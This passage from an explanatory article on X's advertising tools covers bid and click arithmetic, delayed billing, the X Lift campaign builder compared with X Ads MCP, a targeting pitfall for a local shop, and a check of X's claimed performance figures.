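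If the $1 bid is the most the advertiser will pay per click, $300 buys at least 300 clicks. X also offers target bidding, in which it tries to keep the average cost within 20% of the chosen figure. At $1.20 a click, $300 buys 250. In its earlier campaign, the shop paid $0.128 a click, and at that rate $300 would have bought about 2,340. X chose $1 for a test of the tools, so it isn't a recommended price.

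An agent's report of yesterday's spending may be slightly too high. X can take up to three days to settle a bill, and the final amount is lower because X removes charges for spam and similar traffic.

### X Lift builds a campaign from a web address

X announced X Lift on October 6, 2026, at Advertising Week New York. An advertiser enters a business's web address, and X's AI offers several ads with pictures and text. The AI can also build the whole campaign, including the targeting, Hutchinson reports. The advertiser chooses among the ads and sets a budget.

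This is closer to Musk's aim than X Ads MCP is, at least for a beginner, because the advertiser doesn't have to register an app or even have an ad to upload. It isn't certain that this uses Grok, because Hutchinson refers only to X's AI, but X's 2025 tool for drafting ads from a web address did.

| Task | X Ads MCP | X Lift |
|---|---|---|
| Make the ad | The agent, on request | X's AI offers several, and the advertiser chooses |
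| Choose the audience | The agent, on request | X's AI can do it |
| Set the budget | The agent, following the advertiser's instructions | The advertiser |
| Start the campaign | The advertiser or the agent | Unclear |
| Change it later | The advertiser or the agent | Unclear |

Choosing among the ads lets the advertiser check the wording and pictures, but it may not catch bad targeting. Suppose a furniture shop delivers only within 50 miles and says so only on its delivery page. X Lift could produce an attractive ad but show it to the whole country, and most of the clicks would be worthless. Before setting a budget, the owner should check the target location and the page the ad links to.

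X Lift is mainly for new advertisers. Engage's *X punta sull'AI con X Lift* (2026) describes it as a tool within Ads Manager for small and medium-sized businesses. X doesn't appear to have said whether it is available to every account or in every country, so advertisers can only be sure by checking Ads Manager.

X doesn't appear to have published any results for X Lift either. Hutchinson suggests it could work well because X trained the system on its own ads. That is a reason to try it, but it doesn't show that the ads sell more.

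In a sales presentation described in Digiday's *Pitch deck*, X said that across its advertising system as a whole, click rates rose by 140%, conversion rates by 43% and advertisers' sales by 37% between August and December 2025. If a conversion rate means sales per click, the first two increases should have more than tripled sales per ad shown (2.4 × 1.43 = 3.43). Total sales could then have risen by only 37% if ads were shown about 60% less often. If X instead meant sales per ad shown, the figures are consistent with almost no change in how often ads were shown. X didn't give enough detail to tell which it meant, and the period ended nine months before X Lift came out.
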